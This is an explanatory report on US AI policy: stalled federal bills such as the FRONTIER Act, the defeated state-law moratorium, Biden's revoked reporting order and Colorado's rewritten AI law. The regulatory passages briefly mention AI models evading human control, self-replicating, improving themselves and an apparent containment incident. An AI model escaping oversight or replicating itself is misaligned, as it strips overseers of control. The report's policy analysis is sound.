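The Future of AI Innovation Act, introduced in April 2024 by Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, got further than most AI bills. It would have given a legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested frontier models. The Biden administration had set up the institute without a statute, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July, and the House science committee approved a similar one in September. In October more than 60 companies and organizations, including OpenAI, asked Congress to authorize the institute by the end of the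 year, but neither chamber held a floor vote.

This bill had committee approval in both chambers and support from industry, so a lack of time explains its failure better than it explains the failure of Canada's AIDA. But Republicans won the White House and the Senate that November, and had little reason to spend the last weeks of the Congress protecting an institute that Biden had created. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A year later, Congress still had not established the center in law, so a few extra weeks probably would not have been enough to pass the bill.

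Mitt Romney left himself even less time to pass a bill. He and three other senators proposed federal oversight of frontier models in April 2024, in a framework that Senator Reed's office announced in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. They did not introduce a bill until December 19, fifteen days before the Congress ended and Romney retired.

### The ten-year moratorium

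In 2025 Republican leaders used a budget bill to avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule, but their main AI measure still failed. In May the House passed a version that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Budget bills of this kind, called reconciliation bills, need only a simple majority in the Senate, but their provisions must mainly concern federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

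Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was worried about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitation. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version but withdrew her support a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium from the bill.

The moratorium had more support than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed. It failed because too many Republicans wanted their states to keep their own laws, not because of the calendar. The Congress had 18 months left, and the moratorium was in a bill that Republicans were determined to pass.

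### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The moratorium had offered opponents no federal rules in exchange for the state ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such an exchange in their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that they published for comment before introducing a bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their view that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

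The bipartisan House draft would have required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the basis in statute that it lacks, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In return, it would have barred states for three years from applying laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. This would have displaced California's law on disclosing training data and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

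The time limit did not satisfy the critics. Brad Carson, president of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

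Obernolte and Trahan then took out the part on frontier models and introduced it on July 23 as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties would grow with the size of the company. Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tiers:

- Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it.
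- A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain a licensed outside organization to assess continuously whether its precautions were adequate.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of danger.

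The bill's preemption clause covers less ground than the draft's, but the sponsors' summary no longer mentions a time limit.

| Measure | What states could not do | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforce most of their AI laws | Ten years in the House version | Senate struck it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Regulate the development of AI models | Three years | Discussion draft; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
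| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | No end date in the summary | Lapses on January 3, 2027, unless enacted |

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI judged the new bill an improvement but still objected to preemption and the lack of any whistleblower channel.

The FRONTIER Act went from draft to bill in seven weeks, which is quick for Congress, but more than three-quarters of the 119th Congress was over when its sponsors introduced it. House members had already introduced nearly 10,000 bills, so it became H.R. 9925. In the announcement from Representative Obernolte's office (2026), *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam said the country needed a bill "that can actually pass this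 Congress". He pushed for a markup in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

By mid-September, sponsors in both chambers were publicly urging their leaders to hold votes on AI bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a similar appeal in the House (Representative Trahan's office, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). These appeals suggest that the bills had stalled. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)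 cited both a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

On November 19, two weeks after the election, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. That left 45 days in this Congress, too few to pass new text through both chambers unless leaders attach it to another bill. The draft SAFE AI Act has the same deadline. The FRONTIER Act update looks more like an opening position for the next Congress, when Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte will not.

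An approaching deadline normally pushes both sides to settle, but this one gives Democrats a reason to wait. If they expect to write a stronger bill in 2027, they lose little by letting a weaker one lapse. Republicans who want a light federal law that overrides state laws have a reason to settle now, because they control the floor only until January 3.

### Why sponsors want a place in the defense bill

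Sponsors who cannot get floor time for a bill can attach it to one that Congress is sure to pass. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, typically in December, and the timing helps sponsors whose own bills are about to lapse.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, became law after its sponsors got it into the defense bill for 2021. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI research. Both houses overrode the veto, the Senate on January 1, 2021, two days before the Congress ended.

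Sponsors who add AI provisions to the annual defense bill give up control over them. A handful of senior members of the armed services committees negotiate the final text in private, and they usually leave out a provision if the chair of the committee responsible for its subject objects. In late 2025, House Republican leaders tried to use the defense bill to revive a proposal to preempt state AI laws, but members of both parties resisted and the leaders gave up in early December. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. Most of the AI provisions in the defense act he signed that month concerned the military's own systems. One provided for a Pentagon steering committee to study the most advanced AI.

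The defense bill therefore works well for narrow AI measures that face no determined opposition. Compulsory testing of private companies' models would need the agreement of the commerce committees, the leaders of both chambers and a president willing to sign. A sponsor with all that support would have little need for the defense bill, except to save time.

### What the 2026 elections change

Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts in November, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January they will hold the committee chairs, which will let them schedule markups and issue subpoenas, according to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026). Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters rated AI and data centers as a crucial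 or major influence on how they voted in the congressional races. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

AI has also become an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer. In a letter released on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper asked both men for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wants rules that support outside evaluation of models, and suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He also proposes a Senate select committee on AI, which Senator Gallego's office had already proposed in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers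 and a joint House-Senate committee, as Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*.

A new committee could help with scattered jurisdiction, but only if the Senate let it write bills. Hickenlooper describes a body that would complement the existing committees. If it could only hold hearings, AI bills would still have to pass through the same committees, and senators might spend the first year learning, as they did in 2023.

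Hashim expects much faster progress, predicting that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. With 56 Senate seats, which seemed possible the morning after the election, Democrats would need only four Republicans to end debate. Hashim thinks Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat, and that AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. He thinks even Trump might sign, having lost faith in the advisers who led the party to defeat.

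The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same result. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that only light rules can become law, because any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

The vote counts support Londono's view. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Even on Hashim's most generous figures, 56 senators and 261 representatives, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Four Republican senators would be enough to send Trump a bill, but not to override his veto. A strong law in 2027 therefore depends mostly on Trump changing his mind, and Hashim concedes that nothing is certain with him.

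The law could still be tougher than Trump would like. He might accept stricter duties in exchange for something his party wants, most obviously preemption of state laws, which many Democrats and safety groups oppose. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Congress could also fail to agree. Its long debate about social media after 2016 produced no meaningful regulation, as the journalist Casey Newton points out in a column summarized in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

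Londono's argument would still partly hold even if Trump signed a strong bill. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the official who writes the detailed rules and licenses the outside assessors. Only the secretary could order a halt to a dangerous model. The bill allows 180 days for the main rules, so if it became law in the spring of 2027 and the department met its deadlines, the rules would be in place before the 2028 election. But Trump's appointees would decide how strictly to apply them until January 2029.

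## How did a new president undo the US reporting rules for AI developers?

The FRONTIER Act would write into law the kind of reporting duty that President Biden imposed without Congress. On October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make the developers of the largest AI models report on their training, security and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

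### What the order required

The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. The term covered general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by finding and exploiting software flaws, or by evading human control. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Companies had to report:

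- their current and planned training of these models, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held each model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

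Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that the FRONTIER Act later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. The rules also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, training a model up to the 10²⁶ threshold would take about eleven and a half days.

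Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. Order 14110 therefore instructed Commerce to use a power it already had.

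Whether the act covered AI safety reports was open to dispute. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the bureau argued that the government needed to know which AI models existed and whether they were reliable and secure, because manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, radar and cybersecurity tools. Some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed use of the act, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer by Americans for Responsible Innovation from the week of the revocation. The act's wording is broad enough for a survey of the AI industry, but a permanent duty to report whether a model might replicate itself is harder to describe as a study of industrial capacity.

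Biden's order used a different power for cloud-computing companies, based on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in April 2015. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring these companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large AI model that could be used for cyberattacks.

Much of the order concerned the government's own work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for testing models. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether models could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Agencies also had to write more than a dozen sets of guidance on subjects such as AI in education, hiring and the screening of housing applicants.

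### The rule that Commerce did not finish

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. Because a survey collects information only once, the bureau wanted a regulation that would require continuing reports. It did not propose one until September 11, more than ten months after Biden signed the order.

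Under the proposal, a company planning to train a model above the threshold within six months would have notified the bureau by email every quarter. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the work would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

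Public comments closed on October 11, less than four weeks before the election, and the Biden administration never published a final rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress could have cancelled a final rule issued that autumn, which would also have barred Commerce from reissuing it. An abandoned proposal creates no such bar, so supporters of the reporting duty may have been better off with an unfinished rule than with one finalized in December.

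Commerce might not have finished the reporting rule even if it had proposed it earlier. Its rule for cloud companies, proposed in January 2024, was also unfinished a year later.

Even a published rule could have failed in practice, as another of Biden's AI rules did. On January 15, 2025, Commerce published controls on exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some closed models. Companies were due to start complying with parts of the rule on May 15. On May 13, the department announced it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, although it had not yet published a formal notice, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The reporting rule would have been even easier to neglect. Companies would have had to give the bureau detailed answers only after it sent them questions, so officials could have made most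 of the rule ineffective by not sending any.

### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 as the 59th item in a list of 78 orders and memoranda by Biden. The revoking order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), opens with complaints about diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", and gives no reason for ending the AI order. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert the law firm Wiley published two days later, said the move had been previewed for several months.

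The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports. On the same day, Trump froze unfinished regulations across the government, which stopped the reporting rule and the rule for cloud companies. He left the underlying legal powers in place. The 2012 order that delegates the Defense Production Act power to Commerce is not on the list of revoked orders, and in March 2025 Trump told Congress that the 2015 cyber emergency remained in effect. His commerce secretary could therefore have sent developers another compulsory survey at any time while the Defense Production Act was in force.

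The inauguration determined the timing, but the new president chose to end the reporting rules. Biden's officials left no regulation behind because they ran out of time. Lack of time doesn't explain why the new administration stopped asking for reports, since it still had the power to demand them.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed officials to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's Order 14110, and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". Agencies were to grant all available exemptions until those changes were complete.

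Americans for Responsible Innovation expected completed projects, such as a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, to survive unless the new administration specifically objected to them. It was less sure about continuing programs. A pilot scheme that gave researchers computing power and data was due to run until January 2026, and the group thought existing projects would probably continue but new ones might not start. The US AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers.

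The rules for agencies' own use of AI changed less than the rhetoric suggested. Trump gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two Biden memos, and it issued a new memo on April 3, 2025, ten days late. Biden's category of "rights- and safety-impacting" uses, which needed extra precautions, became "high-impact" uses. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* found that the new examples still covered medical devices, critical infrastructure and biometric identification. They no longer mentioned election integrity or copying a person's voice without consent. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the precautions in place. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution for a particular system, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

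Trump also revoked only some of Biden's AI orders right away. Order 14141, which Biden signed in his last week to speed up data center construction on federal land, was not on the January list. It lasted until July 23, 2025, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

### What replaced the reports

No order replaced the reporting duty for more than 16 months. Then on June 2, 2026, Trump signed Order 14409, on innovation and security in advanced AI. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the new order asks companies to cooperate and explicitly rules out licensing or approval before release. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days to assess a model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), while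 the final order allows 30.

| | Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access to models |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations, until Commerce set its own test | Those that pass a classified test of cyber capability |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures, red-team results | Up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it |
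| Main risks in view | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations, self-replication | Cyberattacks |

The Research Service warns that voluntary access will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials define the covered models narrowly. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Trump's officials thus gave one company a compulsory instruction while refusing to set a rule for all developers. Developers could have planned for Biden's quarterly deadlines, but such an intervention is much harder to plan for. Order 14409 is also an executive order, so the next president can revoke it as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

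### Would a statute have helped?

Congress can protect a policy from the next president by *codifying* it, or writing it into a statute. Much federal AI policy is still only partly protected this way. When GAO, Congress's audit office, examined what agencies had to do about AI, it reviewed five laws and six executive orders. The requirement that federal agencies keep a public inventory of their AI uses appears in both statute and executive order, so it offers a test of how well codifying protects a policy.

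Trump started the inventory of federal AI uses with Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020, seven weeks before the end of his first term. Biden left the order in place, and agencies compiled the first lists under his administration. Congress then wrote the inventory into the Advancing American AI Act, part of the annual defense bill that became law on December 23, 2022. The act requires the OMB director to make each agency keep an inventory of its AI uses, including planned ones, and publish it as far as practicable. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

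FedScoop reported that early inventories were late, inconsistent and sometimes wrong. The 2023 list had about 700 uses. The 2024 list had 2,133 from 41 agencies, though some of the increase came from better reporting.

The inventory survived the change of president in 2025. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) based it on the 2022 act, Trump's 2020 order and the new April memorandum. After a government shutdown disrupted the original timetable, agencies had to submit their lists by December 22, 2025, and publish them by January 28, 2026. The guidance also contains a small sign that the statute mattered. To spare agencies from listing every use of common office software, OMB let them report 20 routine uses, such as transcribing meetings, collectively, but said that, "to fulfill statutory obligations", they could not leave these out altogether.

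This is still a weak test of codification, because the inventory might well have survived as an order alone. Trump had little reason to end a program he had started, and the inventory places no requirements on private companies. The reporting duty would have been a better test, because Trump opposed it, but Congress never codified it.

The inventory's protection is also temporary. The act requires OMB to enforce it only "for a period of 5 years", starting no later than 60 days after enactment. Unless Congress has extended that period, the statutory duty will end around February 2028, and the inventory will again depend on an order and a memorandum. A president who took office in January 2029 could end the inventory without asking Congress.

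### How long do executive orders last?

Most executive orders last much longer than Biden's AI order did. In a 2017 article, the political scientist Sharece Thrower examined revocations of orders from 1937 to 2013. *Persistent unilateral action* (Foster, 2024) summarizes Thrower's main findings. An order is more likely to last if the current president is politically aligned with the one who issued it, and if the order rests on strong statutory authority. Orders from periods of divided government, when the president's party does not control both houses of Congress, also last longer. Thrower attributes this to presidents writing more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress, which gives later presidents less reason to object.

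Researchers later extended these data to nearly 6,500 orders, up to January 18, 2021. They suspected that an order's content mattered as well as its politics. Some orders do things that a successor cannot easily reverse, such as selling land, declassifying documents or moving troops. Others only set rules that officials must keep applying. The researchers sorted 63% of the orders into these two groups using automatic text searches, and sorted the rest by reading them without knowing the date or the president.

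Presidents never revoked 74% of the orders, excluding ceremonial ones such as those creating medals. They revoked 21% of the orders with hard-to-undo results and 30% of the others. To separate the effect of politics, the researchers used a statistical model that accounted for war, inflation and whether an election was near. They estimated that an order had, on average, an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher when the order dated from a period of unified government.

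These figures count only formal revocations, and the researchers had to assume that officials carried out each order as written, so an order that officials ignored appears to have survived. An order can also have lasting effects after it is revoked. In 2015 Obama recalled certain armored vehicles and other military equipment from local police, and the Defense Department scrapped much of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the vehicles were gone, and the revocation had no practical effect on what the police received. The figures also average across decades of mostly routine orders, which few successors would bother to revoke.

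Government was divided when Order 14110 was issued in October 2023, because Republicans controlled the House, and the order cited a statute for its main duty. According to Thrower's findings, both should have helped the order last. But the next president belonged to the other party, and the order's main results were easy to undo. It started processes and asked for continuing reports, which end when officials stop asking for them. The government still has the answers to the 2024 survey, but a company's training plans from that year have little value now.

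The AI order's revocation also fits a pattern of much more aggressive reversal than in the past. Biden signed 162 executive orders, and Trump revoked 67 of them, about 41%, in a single document that listed 78 items. A later order rescinded more. Some of the revoked orders were routine, such as the one setting the order of succession at the Agriculture Department, and one change of president is not enough to establish a trend. But the historical average of 11% is probably too low an estimate of the risk to a new AI order, at least when the presidency changes party.

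### Can an order build its own support?

David Foster, a political scientist at Florida State University, argues that the legal weakness of executive orders explains less about why they are reversed than people think. Groups with strong political support can use it to get Congress to pass a law and later to defend that law. Weaker groups have to settle for an order from a friendly president, which they often cannot defend. Orders would then be reversed more often than laws even if both were legally just as easy to reverse. But an order can last if it strengthens its supporters before an opponent takes office.

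Foster models this formally in two periods. Policy is a point on a line, starting at zero. In the first period, a president on the left faces a Congress that will not go as far left. The president can move policy by order, but only to −*d*, the limit of presidential discretion. In the second period, opponents on the right hold both the presidency and Congress and want policy at a point *p*, to the right of −*d*.

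Two interest groups spend resources to influence these politicians. If the left group spends *L* and the right group spends *R*, the politicians act as if their preferred point were *p* + *R* − *L*. For the earlier order to survive in full, this point must be no further right than −*d*, so the left group must outspend the right by at least *p* + *d*. If *d* is 1 and *p* is 0.5, for example, it must outspend the right by at least 1.5. The key assumption is that each group's budget depends on the previous period's policy. An order that makes its supporters richer or more numerous can therefore give them the resources they need to protect it.

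Foster's main example is cannabis. Obama's Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing drug laws against cannabis markets that states had legalized. Trump's first attorney general, Jeff Sessions, withdrew those instructions in January 2018, but two years later there was no clear sign that federal enforcement had resumed. By then the state markets had grown into an industry with money and political allies. Foster contrasts this with the ban on federal aid to foreign organizations that provide or promote abortion. Since Ronald Reagan introduced the ban, Democratic presidents have dropped it and Republican ones have restored it, and neither side has gained lasting strength from it.

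The model shows how an order could last, but not how often orders do. Obama's cannabis policy survived partly because prosecutors could preserve it by doing nothing, whereas a reporting requirement lapses unless officials send out questions, read the answers and pursue companies that do not reply.

Order 14110 also had little chance to win supporters who would defend it. It was in force for less than 15 months, whereas the cannabis industry had years to grow. The bureau estimated that the order's reporting duty affected at most about 15 companies, and they bore the cost. The main beneficiaries were government officials, because the Defense Production Act keeps such reports confidential. Researchers, insurers and customers never saw the information, so they never came to depend on it. If the order had required companies to publish a version of their reports, more people outside government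 would have had a reason to object when Trump revoked it.

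## Why are US state AI laws vetoed, postponed and rewritten?

Because Congress has not regulated AI developers, most American rules on private companies' AI come from the states. A new president cannot revoke a state law, but the state's own legislators can rewrite it before its requirements apply. Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before any company had to comply. Governors in California and Virginia vetoed major AI bills, and New York's governor signed one only after legislators agreed to weaken it.

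### Colorado postpones its law

Colorado's act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help make "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers, who build these systems, and deployers, the employers, lenders and others who use them, to take reasonable care to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful bias in a system's results.

Colorado modeled its act on a Connecticut bill that a veto threat essentially killed. A day later, Colorado's legislators passed their version on the last day of their session, according to MultiState. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former tech entrepreneur, signed it on May 17, 2024, "with reservations". Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he urged industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the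 act took effect. They had more than 20 months, because the duties would not begin until February 1, 2026. Richards (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, thought Polis's statement "sounded more like a veto".

Business groups immediately started lobbying for changes. A week after the signing, the lenders' association AFSA (2024) and other organizations wrote to Governor Polis that the bill had left the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns unaddressed. The act's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, agreed to work with the governor and the tech industry on amendments. No amendments passed in the 2025 regular session, and a last-minute attempt to postpone the act also failed.

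That August, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million, and put the AI act back on the agenda. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) describes five days of negotiations. By Sunday night, leading Democrats thought they had the outline of a deal. It included joint and several liability, which would have let a person harmed by a discriminatory system recover full damages from either its developer or its deployer. Tech companies objected, and the deal collapsed on Monday.

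Rodriguez then cut the bill to one change, which moved the law's start date to June 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 32 to 2 (The Sum & Substance, *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*). Polis signed it on August 28 (Akin, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025).

That autumn a working group of legislators, officials and other interested parties began looking for a compromise. It published a proposal on March 17, 2026, but its members said the proposal needed more work, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined xAI's side on April 24. Three days later a federal magistrate judge granted a joint motion to suspend enforcement, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The judge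 therefore did not have to decide whether the act was constitutional.

The replacement, SB 26-189, appeared on May 1, less than two weeks before the session ended. It passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Seven legislators voted against it. Its main duties take effect on January 1, 2027.

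### The old and new duties

The new act mostly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them challenge the results. It drops the requirements to look for discrimination in advance. The table compares the 2024 act with the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI in consequential decisions | Technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision |
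| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk-management programs and impact assessments | Deployers must have them | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | None |
| Information from developers | Uses and risks, plus a public summary | Uses, limits, categories of training data and instructions, for deployers only |
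| Notice to consumers | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The new act also settles the liability dispute that caused the 2025 deal to fail. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how responsible each was. The act creates no new joint and several liability, but it voids contracts that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto its business partner.

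Lawyers and consumer advocates disagree about how many companies the act covers. Consumer Finance Monitor says it ends the old exemptions for federally regulated businesses, while EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says it exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions. Both are partly right. The act has no exemption for small companies, but it treats many insurers as already compliant under separate state rules and excludes most uses by health care providers, except in employment.

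A sunset clause ends the 60-day period for fixing violations on January 1, 2030, so the act will become stricter unless legislators extend the period. The clause also ends the attorney general's annual report on enforcement, which will make it harder to see whether the stricter version works. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 to enforce rules across hiring, lending, housing and insurance, because it assumed the work would need less than half of one full-time employee.

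### Did the deadlines cause the rewrite?

After Polis signed the 2024 act, its duties would begin automatically unless legislators changed the law again. Opponents therefore had to win a vote, but the long wait gave them two regular sessions and a special session to try. A delay was also much easier to pass than new duties. In August 2025, legislators could not agree on who should be liable for discrimination, but nearly every senator voted to postpone the act by five months.

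The new date was also more useful to opponents than the old one. February 1 was 18 days after the start of the 2026 session, so the act would have been in force for most of the negotiations. June 30 was almost seven weeks after the session's end, so companies could bargain for the whole session without having to comply, and no consumer had yet received a notice or an explanation that they might have wanted to keep. Foster argues that a policy made by executive order can win supporters while it operates. If the same is true of laws, the act lost that chance because it never took effect.

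However, the wait before the act took effect probably also helped get it signed. Polis gave the time this left for improvements as one reason for signing, and he might have vetoed an act that took effect in three months.

The lawsuit and federal pressure came too late to explain most of this. Polis had asked for changes in May 2024, when Biden was president. Legislators postponed the act in August 2025, before Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. The working group also started before the order, and it published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued. Polis needed little federal pressure since, according to EPIC, he had publicly supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

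The suit may still have hurried legislators and influenced which provisions they kept. EPIC notes that the new act removed many of the provisions xAI was challenging. But the session's end and the June 30 start date were already good reasons to hurry. CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026) quotes Senate Minority Leader Lisa Frizell as saying the bill "just flew through, because everybody knows how important it is". The start date may also have prompted the lawsuit. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the suit as a sign of growing concern that legislators would not amend the act in time.

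The deadlines thus determined when the rewrite happened, and the long wait made the rewrite easier, but the main cause was that the original act never had secure political support. Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who also wanted changes, were in office throughout, so no election brought the act's opponents to power. Most of the act's supporters eventually voted to replace it.

### Did delay fix unworkable rules?

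Business groups argue that the delay prevented damage. School boards and school executives said in 2025 that they could not afford to comply by February. The Boulder Chamber had talked to companies that were pausing expansions or reconsidering moves to Colorado. Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, thanked Rodriguez for allowing more time "instead of pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process".

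Even the act's defenders accepted some of this. Rodriguez had been trying since 2024 to shorten its disclosures and simplify its appeals. The extra months also produced a much broader agreement than the special session had. Representative Brianna Titone, who sponsored the 2024 act, took her name off the 2025 bill because she would not support "kicking the can down the road", but she cosponsored the 2026 replacement.

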